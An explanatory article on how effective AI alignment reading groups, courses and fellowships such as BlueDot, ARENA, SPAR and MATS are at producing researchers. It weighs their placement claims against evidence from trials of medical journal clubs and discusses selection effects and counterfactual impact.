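# How effective are reading groups and fellowships at producing alignment researchers?

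## What are these programmes, and what would count as success?

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend, and how to find out when they do not. Much of it is experimental. Researchers examine the internal workings of models (interpretability), test what models can and will do (evaluations), or design safeguards that should hold even if a model works against them (control). Others do mathematics or philosophy. Alignment is part of AI safety, a wider field that also includes policy and security. The whole field is small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety, up from 300 in 2022, and that another 500 did non-technical work.

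Most sciences train their researchers through doctorates, but alignment does so only in part. One reason is that a doctorate takes four years or more, while the models that alignment researchers study change every few months. Another is that employers want people now. *Why I'm excited about AI safety talent development initiatives* describes key institutions competing hard for a small pool of people who are qualified, productive and already know the field. Some organisers also think that universities miss good candidates. The research fellowship MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) says in *MATS Winter 2027 applications are now open* that it looks for people whom traditional routes might overlook, including technical researchers with no background in machine learning.

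### From the reading group to the fellowship

The easiest programme to join is a reading group, a small group that meets regularly to discuss assigned texts, with or without a facilitator. Safe AI Lausanne's *AI Safety Reading Group*, which started in March 2026, meets for 90 minutes every other Wednesday and welcomes newcomers. The *AI Safety Evals Reading Group*, hosted by Andreas Turanski, meets online every week, and anyone can sign up, suggest a paper or volunteer to present one. In nine of its 30 sessions between mid-January and early August 2026, presenters discussed their own work. The group resembles what doctors call a journal club, which discusses and criticises published research papers. Open groups like these accept everyone, which makes their effect harder to measure because there are no rejected applicants to compare with the members.

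A facilitated course adds a syllabus and a teacher. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* is free, runs online and takes 30 hours over either six days or six weeks. For each unit, participants spend two to three hours reading and writing, then join a two-hour video call with about eight peers, led by an AI safety expert. People have to apply, but BlueDot Impact gives no acceptance rate and encourages people to apply even if they do not quite fit its description of the audience. It says it has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022 across all its courses.

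Bootcamps are full-time technical courses that last from about a week to several weeks, in which participants mostly do exercises rather than original research. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, held its ninth bootcamp in London from 5 October to 6 November 2026. According to the *ARENA 9.0 Call for Applicants*, participants spend most of the early days programming in pairs. They build and train a small language model, learn the basics of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and construct an evaluation of their own. They spend the last week on a short project, typically replicating a published paper. ARENA planned for around 30 participants and selected them through an application form, a coding assessment and an interview. The call gives no acceptance rate. ARENA covers travel, housing and food but pays no stipend.

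The next step up is part-time, supervised original research. SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, pairs newcomers with professionals for three months of remote work, at 5 to 20 hours a week according to SPAR's *Research program for AI risks*. *SPAR Spring 2026* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025) announced more than 130 projects for the round from 16 February to 16 May. Each mentor picks their own mentees, so an applicant's chances of being accepted depend on which projects they apply to and how many. In autumn 2025, according to SPAR's *Advice for applying*, 13% of people who applied to one or two projects were accepted, compared with 20% for three to five and 33% for six to ten. One project drew 249 applications and another drew five.

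A full-time research fellowship is a selective programme, usually of two to six months, in which a cohort does research under mentors. MATS's *Summer 2026* page describes a programme of 10 to 12 weeks at 40 hours a week, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. Fellows can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, and most also meet weekly with a research manager, a staff member who helps them plan and deal with obstacles. In an analysis of its selection process, MATS (2026) counted about 2,200 applicants and 120 offers for that cohort, or roughly one offer for every 18 applicants. The Pivotal fellowship in London is smaller and usually more selective. It lasts nine weeks and takes about 25 people, and Häberli, Tilman and colleagues (2026), in *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open (deadline May 3)*, put its usual acceptance rate at around 3%. ERA's *Summer 2026 Fellowship* in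 Cambridge ran for ten weeks.

Some fellows train for much longer than their programme's stated length. MATS offers extensions of six to 12 months and has recently accepted roughly 80% of the fellows who applied for one. Pivotal offers extensions of up to six months and accepted about 90% of those who applied in the last cohort. Some alumni have therefore had more than a year of funded, supervised research, while others have had nine weeks.

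The formats also differ widely in hours. A year of fortnightly meetings in Lausanne takes about 39 hours, not counting the reading. Five weeks at ARENA would take 200 hours if participants worked 40 hours a week. A SPAR project takes between 65 and 260 hours, and twelve weeks at MATS take 480 before any extension. Their effects probably differ too, so evidence about one programme may not apply to another.

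People also move from one format to the next, and the organisers intend them to. BlueDot Impact lists ARENA, SPAR and MATS among the places its alumni go. SPAR advises technical applicants to complete the ARENA curriculum. ARENA's call for applicants mentions alumni who went on to MATS and Pivotal. A researcher hired by a laboratory may have been through four programmes, and each can fairly count the hire as a success, so adding up the programmes' totals would count that researcher four times.

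### Four levels of outcome

MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. Fellowships usually present a placement rate like this as their main result, and a reader could take it as an answer to any of four questions: whether participants learned, whether they entered the field, whether they entered because of the programme, and whether the field gained a researcher it would otherwise have lacked.

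Hanna is a software engineer who has spent a year reading alignment papers in the evenings. She applies to a twelve-week fellowship with 60 places and gets in. Six months after it ends, she starts work at an AI safety organisation.

Hanna learned something if she can now do things she could not do before. These could include technical skill and critical appraisal, which means judging whether a study's methods support its conclusions. Mentors tend to prize research judgment, also called research taste, which means choosing promising questions, scoping projects and knowing when to stop. To show that Hanna learned, an evaluator has to measure these abilities before and after the programme, or compare her with someone who did not attend. Whether she enjoyed the summer is a separate question. Pivotal's fellows rate their programme 8.8 out of 10 for quality, but Häberli and colleagues themselves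 caution that satisfaction scores are easy to game and do not measure research impact.

Learning and entering the field are separate outcomes, and neither proves the other. Hanna might have learned a great deal and gone back to her old job. If an employer in the field hired her, it may have been for skills she already had, or because getting through a selective admissions process is itself a good sign. "The field" can also include more than alignment research. MATS has tracks in policy, biosecurity and founding organisations as well as technical research, so an alumnus can be counted in the 75% without doing any alignment research.

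Programmes often survey their alumni about their careers. When Hanna fills in such a survey, her answers are self-report, meaning evidence that consists of a participant's own account. This works well enough for a plain fact such as her current employer, provided that people answer. Suppose 30 of 60 fellows reply, which is a response rate of 50%, and 24 of those 30 work in the field. The fellowship can truthfully state that 80% of respondents work in the field. Among all 60 fellows, the share could be as low as 40%, if none of the non-respondents do, or as high as 90%, if they all do. The non-respondents are unlikely to be a random half, because people with good news are more likely to reply. MATS warns that its own alumni survey is opt-in and skews towards engaged and successful alumni, and recommends treating the results as an upper bound. Looking up every fellow's public career record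 avoids this particular problem.

Suppose the survey also asks Hanna whether she would have got the job without the fellowship, and she ticks "probably not". This self-report is much weaker evidence than her report of where she works, because she couldn't observe what would have happened without the fellowship. She may give the organisers too much credit out of gratitude, or too little out of pride in her own efforts.

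What the question is after is the counterfactual effect: the difference between what happened to participants and what would have happened to them without the programme. Estimating it takes a comparison group, people similar to the fellows who did not take part. Say the organisers look up all 60 fellows and find 75% in the field, then look up everyone they rejected and find 30%. The gap is 45 percentage points, and it would be a mistake to credit the fellowship with all of it. The organisers chose people like Hanna, who had already put in a year of evenings, and such people were likelier to get there anyway. That part of participants' success, the part that comes from who was admitted, is the selection effect. If half of the fellows would have entered the field regardless, the sum works out like this:

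- selection effect: 50% − 30% = 20 points
- counterfactual effect: 75% − 50% = 25 points

Nobody can observe the 50%, so every serious method of evaluation has to estimate it. The cleanest is to hold a lottery among qualified applicants, which makes the winners and losers alike on average in everything except the programme. Organisers who won't use a lottery can compare participants with applicants who scored just below the admission line. SPAR tells rejected applicants that the difference between accepted and rejected candidates can be small, which is encouraging for this comparison. Even so, a 2026 audit of 17 programmes found that none had published a comparison group of any kind.

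In such a comparison, some of the rejected applicants would still receive much of the same training, because MATS routinely admits people who have applied several times, and ARENA puts its teaching materials online and maintains a Slack group for those who study alone. The gap between the groups would therefore understate what training does for someone who would otherwise get none. The result would also depend on when the study measured it. Perhaps Hanna would have found a similar job eighteen months later without the programme. A study that checked on her after one year would then find a large effect, and one that checked after three years would find none, even though the field had gained eighteen months of her work.

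Even if a programme made a real difference to Hanna's career, the field may not have gained. If her employer had one vacancy and an equally good runner-up, hiring her is a case of displacement, and the organisation has the same number of researchers doing work of the same quality as it would have had without her. The field still gains if the runner-up finds another alignment job, if Hanna is a much better researcher than the runner-up, or if she starts an organisation that creates posts. We can't judge this from data about Hanna alone, because it depends on employers and on the other candidates. There are many other candidates, since some 2,000 to 2,500 people are due to finish research fellowships in 2026.

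### Why compare with medicine and graduate school?

Medicine and graduate education have been training researchers for far longer, and they have better evidence about it. Medical teachers have run randomised trials of journal clubs. Biomedical funders score their applicants, keep the scores, and can follow the careers of both successful and unsuccessful applicants for decades. The NRMP (2026), which matches doctors in the United States to training posts, recorded 15,846 active applicants across its fellowship matches for the 2026 appointment year, about seven times as many as applied to MATS for the summer. Those doctors go through organised national matches, whereas alignment fellowships each run their own admissions, so a person whom one programme counts as rejected may be taking part in another.

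The limits of this comparison depend on the level of outcome. Trials of journal clubs provide evidence mainly about learning. They cannot show whether a reading group draws anyone into a field, because the doctors in them were already in medicine and would stay in it whichever group they were assigned to. Alignment also has no equivalent of the medical licence, which settles who is a doctor, so two people who track the same alumni can reach different placement rates because they define the field differently.

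Differences in length also make comparison difficult. A doctorate or a medical research fellowship takes years, so a benefit from one is weak evidence that twelve weeks of training would help. Journal clubs may meet for only an hour or so a month, so even if they turned out to teach very little, a full-time fellowship with a mentor could still teach a lot.

The largest difference between medicine and alignment may be how far researchers agree on what counts as good work. Experienced readers mostly agree on whether a clinical trial concealed its randomisation or lost too many patients to follow-up, so an examiner can set a test on these questions and mark it. Alignment researchers can agree that an experiment lacked a control and still disagree about whether that line of work makes advanced AI safer. Medicine's tests of critical appraisal could probably be adapted for alignment with modest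 changes, but there is no agreed test of research judgment to adapt, and programmes mostly rely on mentors' opinions.

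## Do journal clubs teach people to judge research?

The medical journal club is probably the closest format to an alignment reading group that researchers have tested in randomised trials. *A review of journal clubs in postgraduate medical education* (Alguire, 1998) found that teaching critical appraisal is a major goal of most clubs. The trials suggest that clubs can teach facts about research methods. The evidence that they make people better at judging a paper is weaker and more mixed, and the encouraging results come from clubs that used written critiques or had a member of staff in charge.

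Knowledge is easy to confuse with skill. In *What is the evidence that postgraduate teaching in evidence based medicine changes anything?*, Coomarasamy and Khan (2004) illustrate the difference with the number needed to treat, which is how many patients must receive a treatment for one of them to benefit. A doctor who can define this number has knowledge, but needs skill to calculate it from the figures in a paper. The doctor's behaviour changes only when they look up the risks and calculate the number for a real clinical problem. Similarly, a reader of alignment papers may know that a model's test score means little if the questions were in its training data, but still not notice when a paper has that problem.

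### What the interns reported and what the test found

Linzer, Brown and colleagues (1988), in *Impact of a medical journal club on house-staff reading habits*, randomised 44 medical interns (doctors in their first stage of hospital training) to a journal club or a series of control seminars. The club ran for a mean of five sessions. Before and after, both groups took a test that covered epidemiology and biostatistics and included appraising an article. The researchers had developed the test by the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts answers the same questions over several rounds and sees the group's answers after each round.

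In the club, 86% of the interns (19 of 22, if the groups were the same size) reported better reading habits, against none in the control group. Knowledge also rose more in the club, by 25% against 6%, according to the Effective Health Care Alliance Programme's *Does teaching critical appraisal to health professionals improve practice or patient outcomes?* (2004). Interns who went to more sessions tended to gain more knowledge, though they may just have been keener. Both groups improved slightly on the appraisal exercise, with no significant difference between them.

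Appraisal scores rose slightly in both groups. The control interns may have improved because they had seen the test before or because they were learning on the wards. Without a control group, the organisers would naturally have credited the rise to the club's five sessions, and anyone who tests a club's members only at the start and the end could make the same mistake.

Linzer and colleagues concluded that a journal club is "a powerful motivator of critical house-staff reading behavior". Their evidence for motivation is the interns' own account, and the test did not show that the interns read more critically.

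The test showed no improvement, but 86% of the interns in the journal club reported one. They may have said the club helped because they knew which group they were in and had given up their time to a club whose purpose was obvious. It is almost as suspicious that nobody in the control group reported an improvement, since one might expect at least a couple of twenty or so new doctors to start reading more for reasons of their own.

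It is also possible that the interns were right about their habits, since someone can read more papers, or start turning to the methods section first, and still miss the flaws. In the studies that Alguire reviewed, residents (doctors training in a specialty) who had been taught critical appraisal reported paying more attention to methods and being more sceptical of conclusions. The studies did not show that these residents read more or read more critically. More scepticism is not necessarily an improvement, because a reader who doubts every paper equally is no better at telling good papers from bad ones.

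The trial may also have been too small to detect a moderate improvement in the interns' skills. With 22 people in each group, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is about 0.85 standard deviations or larger (a standard deviation measures how widely people's scores are spread). That would be a large improvement from five meetings. The result is therefore weak evidence that journal clubs fail to teach appraisal. It is stronger evidence that members can rate a club highly in a survey even when a test of the skill it set out to teach detects no benefit.

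Later reviewers disagree about whether the trial changed reading habits. Coomarasamy and Khan list it as showing no change in behaviour, which is hard to reconcile with the 86%, and they omit its appraisal exercise.

In the wider literature, members' confidence has improved more consistently than their performance. *From Learning to Decision-Making* describes a 2011 review of 18 journal club studies by Harris and colleagues. Confidence in critical appraisal improved in all seven studies that measured it, appraisal test scores in five of seven, and reading behaviour in five of 11. *Planning and executing orthopedic journal clubs* also reports more improvement on self-assessments than on objective measures. The review's test results are still better than the interns' trial would suggest, but few of its studies were randomised. Researchers who only compared members' scores before and after could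 easily have been misled in the way described above.

### An internet club for surgeons

*Teaching practicing surgeons critical appraisal skills with an Internet-based journal club* (MacRae, Regehr and colleagues, 2004) reported a much better result. The study randomly assigned practising general surgeons who had agreed to take part to a journal club or a control group. The club group received clinical articles with accompanying articles on research methods, discussed them on an email list, and received critiques of the clinical content and the methods. The control group received only the clinical articles. Afterwards, 55 surgeons took a previously validated two-hour test of critical appraisal.

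The club group averaged 58% and the control group 50%, with a standard deviation of 8 points in each. MacRae and colleagues put the effect at 1.06 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average surgeon in the club did better than about 85% of the control group. The club's members still missed 42% of the marks on average, and group membership accounted for only 22% of the variation in scores.

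An effect this large would very probably have shown up among the 44 interns, so their club most likely taught less. This may be because the surgeons had a text on method to go with the paper and critiques to check their own verdicts against, or because they were experienced doctors who had volunteered. The trial tested the whole package at once, so it can't show which part caused the effect. But it counts against the idea that reading papers is enough by itself, since the control surgeons had the same clinical articles.

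The comparison covers only the surgeons who took the test. If less able or less diligent members of the club were more likely to skip the test, the club's average score would be misleadingly high.

### Moderated and unmoderated groups

The same research group then compared an internet journal club with a live one in a randomised trial across several centres. *A Moderated Journal Club Is More Effective than an Internet Journal Club* (McLeod, MacRae and colleagues, 2010) reports that the live, moderated club was more effective. The group had hypothesised that web-based learning would be as effective as a standard club, according to the trial's entry in a public register, ISRCTN's *Randomised controlled trial comparing the effectiveness of a web based journal club* (2008).

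The researchers planned to recruit about 200 residents from surgical training programmes in Canada and the United States. They assigned whole programmes rather than individuals to one format or the other. Both groups were to work through eight packages of articles and expert reviews.

In the standard format, residents read the articles beforehand and met once a month under a staff surgeon, who prompted the discussion. They received the expert reviews at the end of the meeting. In the internet format, residents got an email each month when the articles were ready, then held a two-week discussion on an email list, starting from a clinical scenario. The expert reviews were posted after the first week. Within a month of finishing, everyone was to take a validated appraisal test in an examination room, with three hours allotted. Two investigators would mark the tests with a standard key.

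The internet group did worse on appraisal, and participation in the online version was low. This doesn't show that groups need a leader, because according to ISRCTN, experts in methodology and surgery were due to facilitate the email discussion. The internet group also had no fixed hour in a room with a senior colleague who might question them about the paper. The trial can't separate the effect of the moderator from the effect of attending.

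A volunteer reading group that meets in person falls between the two formats. It has a fixed hour, but often no expert, and attendance is optional. The result is therefore more concerning for online discussion channels than for small groups that meet every fortnight. Not having an expert probably does make a group less effective, because members can agree on a mistaken reading of a paper without noticing, but this trial did not test that. To find out, researchers would have to randomise people to similar live groups with and without a moderator.

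The evidence on whether live teaching works better than online learning is mixed. In *Teaching evidence based medicine to surgery residents*, Ahmadi and colleagues (2012) found two randomised trials that compared online learning with lectures or a journal club. Residents in the journal club scored significantly better in one trial, and the other found no significant difference. Ahmadi and colleagues judged the overall quality of the studies to be poor, and could not tell which elements of a journal club matter most for learning.

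### How much evidence there is

Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, has reviewed the teaching of critical appraisal more than once. For *Teaching critical appraisal skills in healthcare settings*, Horsley, Hyde and colleagues screened 11,057 titles and abstracts and included three trials, involving 272 people. The current citation is from 2022, but the search stopped in June 2011. Participants' knowledge improved significantly in two of the three trials. The reviewers rated the risk of bias as unclear and concluded that low-intensity teaching may produce modest gains.

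Two of the three trials are those of the 44 interns and the surgeons' internet club. The third, *Critical appraisal skills training for health care professionals* (Taylor, Reeves and colleagues, 2004), tested a half-day workshop. The researchers invited 1,305 practitioners in the south-west of England and randomly assigned the 145 who applied to the workshop or a waiting list. In the workshop, small groups appraised a systematic review, an article that gathers and assesses all the studies on a question. Six months later, both groups answered a questionnaire and wrote a critique of a different review. The markers did not know which group each person had been in.

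The workshop group scored 2.6 points higher on knowledge, on a scale from −18 to +18. Markers scored the critiques separately on how well people had appraised the review's methods, results and relevance. Only the score for results differed significantly, by 1.2 points (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 2.4), and that difference was no longer significant when the researchers compared people by whether they had actually attended. They found no significant change in attitudes, and hardly any in reading habits. The workshop cost about £250 per person, more than half of it for the participants' own time.

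The missing data are a bigger problem than the small effects. Six months after the half-day workshop, 21 of the 73 people in the workshop group returned a critique, compared with 43 of 72 on the waiting list. Those in the workshop group who did were probably its more motivated members, which would make the workshop look more effective than it was.

In this trial, the workshop group was only slightly more confident about appraising papers than the waiting-list group, and the difference was not significant. This may be because of how the researchers measured confidence. Taylor and colleagues had both groups rate their present confidence months after the workshop, then compared the ratings. Many course surveys instead ask participants on the last day whether they feel more confident than before. That wording encourages people to say yes, and without a comparison group, there is no way to tell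 how many would have said yes anyway.

Dropout reduced the Cochrane review's evidence on appraisal skills to 160 of the 272 people who had entered the trials, according to SUPPORT Summaries (2016), which publishes short assessments of reviews. Subtracting the interns and the people in the workshop trial from the 272 implies that 83 surgeons entered the internet club trial, and that about a third of them never took the test. SUPPORT Summaries rated the certainty of the evidence as very low for appraisal skills and low for knowledge. It also says that a half-day workshop supported the interns' journal club, so the club meetings may not account for everything the interns learned.

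There are more reviews of this subject than good trials. Young, Rohwer and colleagues (2014), in *What Are the Effects of Teaching Evidence-Based Health Care (EBHC)?*, collected 16 systematic reviews. The reviews cited 171 studies in total, but only 81 remained after removing duplicates, and 37 of those appeared in more than one review. So when several reviews agree, it's often because they counted the same studies. Young and colleagues found that journal clubs appeared to improve reading behaviour and knowledge of epidemiology and statistics, but not appraisal skills. Interactive online courses with guided appraisal did improve practising clinicians' skills, which fits the result for the surgeons.

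More hours have not always helped, although some clubs may be too short. Coomarasamy and Khan list a controlled study by Fu (1999) of a journal club that met for 90 minutes a week for 12 weeks, or 18 hours in total. Fu found no change in knowledge, skills or behaviour. They also list a controlled study by Smith (2000) of a course that ran for two hours a week for seven weeks, or 14 hours in total, and improved skills on written tests. Neither study was randomised, so the groups may have differed from the start. Still, the two studies suggest that what people do in the sessions matters at least as much as the number of hours.

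Experts have long complained about this evidence. In an editorial, Sackett and Parkes (1998) reported that investigators who reviewed it found it "reminiscent of the pre-RCT era", before randomised trials became the standard way to test treatments.

### Teaching inside the day's work

Coomarasamy and Khan claim, more hopefully, that teaching works better when it's part of people's ordinary work. They compared standalone teaching, such as a classroom course or a typical journal club, with clinically integrated teaching, in which doctors look for and assess evidence about the patients they are treating that day. They included 23 studies, 18 of standalone teaching and five of integrated teaching, with two randomised trials in each group. Both kinds of teaching improved knowledge, but Coomarasamy and Khan concluded that only integrated teaching also improved skills, attitudes and behaviour.

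The idea is plausible because doctors who need an answer about a patient have a reason to look for it and can use what they find straight away. On a course, someone else picks the topic, and most people forget the material before they need it. The authors suggest that a journal club can become integrated if its members choose papers to answer current clinical problems.

The evidence that integrated teaching improves appraisal is weaker than their summary suggests. Only two of the integrated studies measured skills. Bradley (2002), a randomised trial, covered framing clinical questions and searching the literature, but not critical appraisal. Librarians taught these skills to doctors using queries from that day's ward round. Grad (2001) did cover appraisal, but it had no control group and relied on participants' assessments of themselves. A fairer summary is that integrated teaching improved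 how doctors look for evidence and may have improved how they judge it.

The comparison between the two kinds of teaching is also indirect. *A cluster randomized controlled trial to evaluate the effectiveness of the clinically integrated RHL evidence-based medicine course* points out that no study in the review compared them with each other. The reviewers compared the results of one group of studies with those of another, with different doctors, teachers and tests. Their later article, *A hierarchy of effective teaching and learning to acquire competence in evidenced-based medicine*, describes this method as a form of "vote-counting", or counting how many studies found an improvement, and notes that most of the tests in those studies were unvalidated. However, the reviewers did give more weight to the randomised trials.

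*The effectiveness of a clinically integrated e-learning course in evidence-based medicine* comes closer to a direct comparison, with a randomised trial of 61 trainees in six obstetrics and gynaecology departments in the Netherlands and the UK. Some took an integrated online course and the others heard lectures with equivalent content. The online group gained 3.5 points more on knowledge, but the confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 9.8, so there may have been no true difference. Attitudes changed by similar amounts in both groups, although Coomarasamy and Khan had thought the case for integration "compelling" on attitudes. The trial did not measure appraisal skill, and with only six departments it could easily have missed a real difference. Still, its results make the advantage of integrated teaching less certain than it seemed in 2004.

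### Which clubs last

A journal club can't teach people much if it soon stops meeting. Alguire looked at regional and national surveys and found that long-lasting clubs with high attendance tended to make attendance mandatory, provide food, and have a programme director who thought the club was important.

These correlations may not be causal. A director who cares about the journal club is likely to make it compulsory, pay for lunch and keep it going, so the lunch itself may have little to do with the club's survival. A club's survival also doesn't show that it teaches well, since a compulsory meeting can continue for decades whether or not anyone learns from it. The finding is of limited practical use for alignment, because an open reading group can provide food but can't make anyone attend.

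### Newer studies, same measures

Recent studies have not settled whether journal clubs teach people to judge research, because they still mostly measure what participants thought of the clubs. Gazzaz and Wali (2026), in *Active learning through journal clubs in pharmacy education*, cite a scoping review that found the same problem in pharmacy, where most studies relied on one-off surveys of students' perceptions.

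Their own study has the same limitation. They surveyed 77 pharmacy students in Saudi Arabia after a second journal club, held three months after the first. The share who picked critical thinking as one of the skills that had improved most rose from 58% to 78%, and the share for data analysis rose from 43% to 60%. Gazzaz and Wali conclude that repeated clubs enhanced students' critical thinking, but the students' answers are the only evidence for this. Neither the overall score for learning outcomes nor confidence in evaluating research rose, and the share who would take part in something similar again fell from 84% to 69%. Two academics had marked the students' presentations against a rubric, which might have provided a more objective measure, but the analysis used only the survey.

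Ewers, Herinek and Köhler (2025), in *Developing future health professions educators' research literacy through pedagogical journal clubs*, are more cautious about what their survey can show. Over five years, they surveyed 94 master's students in Berlin about a course in which the students organised their own journal clubs. The students held four meetings a semester, using standard appraisal checklists and papers their teachers had chosen. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated the likelihood that the clubs had improved their research literacy at 7.1 on average, and 82% felt more aware of the methodological quality of studies. They gave a lower average rating, 4.8, to the likelihood that they would run such a club at their future workplace, and they rated lack of time as the most likely obstacle.

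The participants most like junior researchers were in *Evidence-Based Medicine Course in Combination With Journal Clubs to Promote Evidence-Based Surgery*, which surveyed 28 surgical PhD students, two residents and 17 senior staff. The students and residents rated their journal clubs 7.4 out of 10, and respondents listed critical appraisal skills among the benefits. But the survey did not test those skills, and 22% of the department's PhD students replied, so enthusiasts may well be overrepresented.

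These ratings are of some use to organisers because they show whether people find the meetings worthwhile, and people who don't will eventually stop coming. But in 1988 the interns rated their reading habits as much improved, and a study that collects only ratings can't show whether its participants are in the same position.

### What carries over to alignment

Appraising papers is only one part of research. In a good reading group, Hanna, the software engineer, might learn to spot that an experiment has no proper baseline, or that a paper reports only the best of ten measures tried. To do research, she would also have to pick a question, write the code, and decide what to do when the first results make no sense. Some of these tasks require research judgment rather than skill at appraising papers.

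None of these randomised trials measured whether participants went on to produce research, which was reasonable because most doctors read papers to treat patients. According to Young and colleagues, Ahmadi and colleagues included research productivity among the outcomes they looked for in their review of surgical training, but the improvements they report are in appraisal skills and statistical knowledge. Even the best result here, the surgeons' eight-point gain, is therefore not direct evidence about whether a reading group helps to make a researcher.

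Alignment reading groups could easily copy the surgeons' package for teaching appraisal. An organiser could pair each paper with a short text on the method it uses, ask members to write down their verdict before the meeting, and then show them a critique by someone who works on the problem. The equivalent of integrated teaching is a group whose members read papers they need for a current project or present their own work. The evidence for that format is weaker, but it also takes the organiser little extra work.

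Alignment groups could also measure how well their members judge research. Even an open group can randomise newcomers to start now or in a few months, as Taylor and colleagues did. Everyone would then critique the same unfamiliar paper, and markers would score the critiques without knowing who wrote them. One group of ten would be far too small. Taylor and colleagues calculated that 145 participants were enough to detect an effect of about half a standard deviation, so a large course would have to run the trial, or many small groups would have to pool their newcomers. The test should take place in a scheduled session, as the surgical residents' trial planned, because so few people in the workshop trial returned a critique they had to write in their own time.

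## Do reading courses and self-run groups bring people into alignment?

A course that did little to improve participants' critical appraisal could still be worth running if it persuaded people to change careers. The most detailed evidence comes from BlueDot Impact, which looked up the people admitted to its 2022 alignment course and found that the number working on AI safety had risen from 18 to 123. However, BlueDot had no comparison group, and most of the newcomers had already wanted to work in the field when they applied. The course probably brought in a few people who would not otherwise have joined the field and helped others join sooner, but it's unclear how much sooner.

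### How BlueDot counted

BlueDot received 450 applications for the course and offered places to 342 people, about three in four. Participants worked through a reading list and discussed it in small groups with a facilitator. Jamie Bernardi, who helped run the course, put the commitment at five hours a week for eight weeks.

The organisers read each person's application, which covered their CV or LinkedIn profile, their experience in AI safety and their career plans, and judged that 18 people (5%) were working on AI safety at the start. In early 2024, they surveyed alumni and checked the same people's LinkedIn profiles, personal websites and blog posts for signs of "AI safety-motivated work". They counted 123 people working more or less full-time on AI safety.

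Searching for everyone avoids the main weakness of alumni surveys. But the organisers had to judge people's motives as well as their jobs, and AI safety is a wider category than alignment research. They may have counted generously. McAleese estimated that the whole field had about 1,100 people in 2025, at least a year after the organisers' count. If both counts used the same definition, one round of one course would account for 11% of the field. That is possible, because people had few other ways to get an introduction to alignment in 2022, but it seems at least as likely that the organisers used a looser definition.

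BlueDot gives the result as 37% of 342, but 123 out of 342 is 36%, and 37% would require a base of 329 to 336 people. The bigger problem is that the 342 are people who received an offer, and the organisers had no reliable record of who attended the sessions or did the reading that year. Some of the 123 may have left after a week, in which case the course deserves little credit for their careers.

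### Twenty redirected, 85 accelerated

Without the original 18, 105 people remain, and BlueDot divides them into two groups. Twenty had expressed no interest in an AI safety career when they applied; they either planned to do something else or had no plans yet. BlueDot compared what they had written in 2022 with what they did afterwards, read their survey answers, and judged that most would not be in the field without the course, though its conclusion counts all 20. The other 85 already wanted to work on AI safety and had tentative plans for getting there. BlueDot credits the course with helping them find good roles sooner and do more in those roles.

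At roughly £440 a student, the course cost some £150,000 if all 342 people took it up. The cost of each additional person in the field depends on how many of the 105 would not have entered it otherwise:

| People who entered because of the course | Cost per person |
|---|---|
| All 105 | about £1,400 |
| All 20 of those with no prior interest | about £7,500 |
| 11 of the 20, the smallest number that counts as "most" | about £13,700 |
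| 5 | about £30,000 |

The table doesn't include the participants' own time. If all 342 had spent 40 hours each, the total would be 13,680 hours. Even at £20 an hour, that time would be worth about £274,000, nearly twice what the course cost to run.

Even so, £30,000 would be a reasonable price for someone who went on to do several years of useful work in the field. The course was cheap enough to be worthwhile if it redirected even a few people, so the main doubt is whether it redirected any.

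### If they were already interested

In 2024, Bernardi objected to figures like these because people who take a course on AI safety are already interested in the subject, so the organisers can't know which of their later steps resulted from the course. Bernardi says most participants had read a book or a few blog posts about AI safety before they applied. Hanna, who had been reading alignment papers for a year before she applied anywhere, would have been one of the 85.

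BlueDot's later recruitment data support the objection. In *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, Jones (2024) traced how people had heard about that spring's course. Of those BlueDot accepted, 20% came through the effective altruism community, which has promoted AI safety for years, and 15% through 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice and recommends work on AI safety. Another 5% came through a few other sources, including MATS. Many of these people were probably already heading into the field before they applied.

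Jones also spot-checked a few applicants BlueDot had turned down and found some who were seriously trying to get into AI safety or had already done so. Jones concluded that BlueDot should probably have accepted them. It also means that some people get into the field without the course, though a few spot checks aren't enough to estimate how many. BlueDot could have learned more by looking up all 108 people it didn't admit in 2022, as it did with the 342.

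Even if all 85 would have entered the field without the course, it may have brought them in sooner. If each started six months earlier, the field would have gained about 42 years of work for £150,000, or around £3,500 per year of work. If each started two weeks earlier, it would have gained a little over three years of work, at about £46,000 per year. BlueDot doesn't estimate how much time the course saved. Its evidence that the course saved any time is what alumni wrote in the survey, and it doesn't report the response rate.

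The claim about the 20 is better supported. The organisers took people's lack of interest from applications written before the course began, so nobody could have revised their answers in hindsight. People applying to an AI safety course also had a reason to exaggerate their interest in AI safety careers, so those who said they had none probably meant it.

But having no plan for such a career doesn't mean they had ruled one out, and all 20 had volunteered for 40 hours of reading and discussion about alignment. OpenAI also released ChatGPT in November 2022, between the course and the follow-up, which led many people to consider working on AI safety for the first time and may have changed the minds of some of the 20. The course probably redirected some of them, but BlueDot's figure of 20 is closer to a maximum than to a best guess.

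The course may work less well for people with no connection to the field, who are the least likely to have entered it otherwise. Jones reports that 33% of participants who came from LinkedIn advertisements in March 2024 dropped out, compared with an average of 17%. None submitted a project that BlueDot rated as high-quality, and no facilitator recommended any of them. The group was too small to prove much, and Jones thought the advertising had been poor. Still, a course that does best with people who are already interested will tend to have a high placement rate but a small counterfactual effect.

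Outsiders are also expensive to find. To recruit for the round after its June 2024 course, BlueDot spent £228 on LinkedIn advertisements for each applicant it accepted through them, and £345 on Twitter (Jones, 2024, *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*). The LinkedIn figure is about half of what BlueDot spent on teaching each student in 2022.

### What happened on the 2024 courses

BlueDot's retrospectives on its 2024 courses are more useful than the 2022 follow-up for finding out what participants did and learned. By 2024 BlueDot was tracking attendance, and Jones reports that 67% of participants attended the eighth session in the June round, down from 71% in March, possibly because BlueDot had added a week. Half of the June participants submitted a project, compared with 36% in March and 17% in February 2023. BlueDot rated 56% of the June projects as high-quality, up from 42% in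 March, so 28% of all participants finished with a high-quality project, up from 15%.

Jones thought project attendance might have risen because of changes BlueDot had made to the project phase. It had kept people in the same groups, given them templates for proposals and write-ups, and asked them to set goals and report on their progress. That sounds plausible, but June was also the first round for which BlueDot formally hired judges, so part of the apparent rise in quality could have come from the change in judges.

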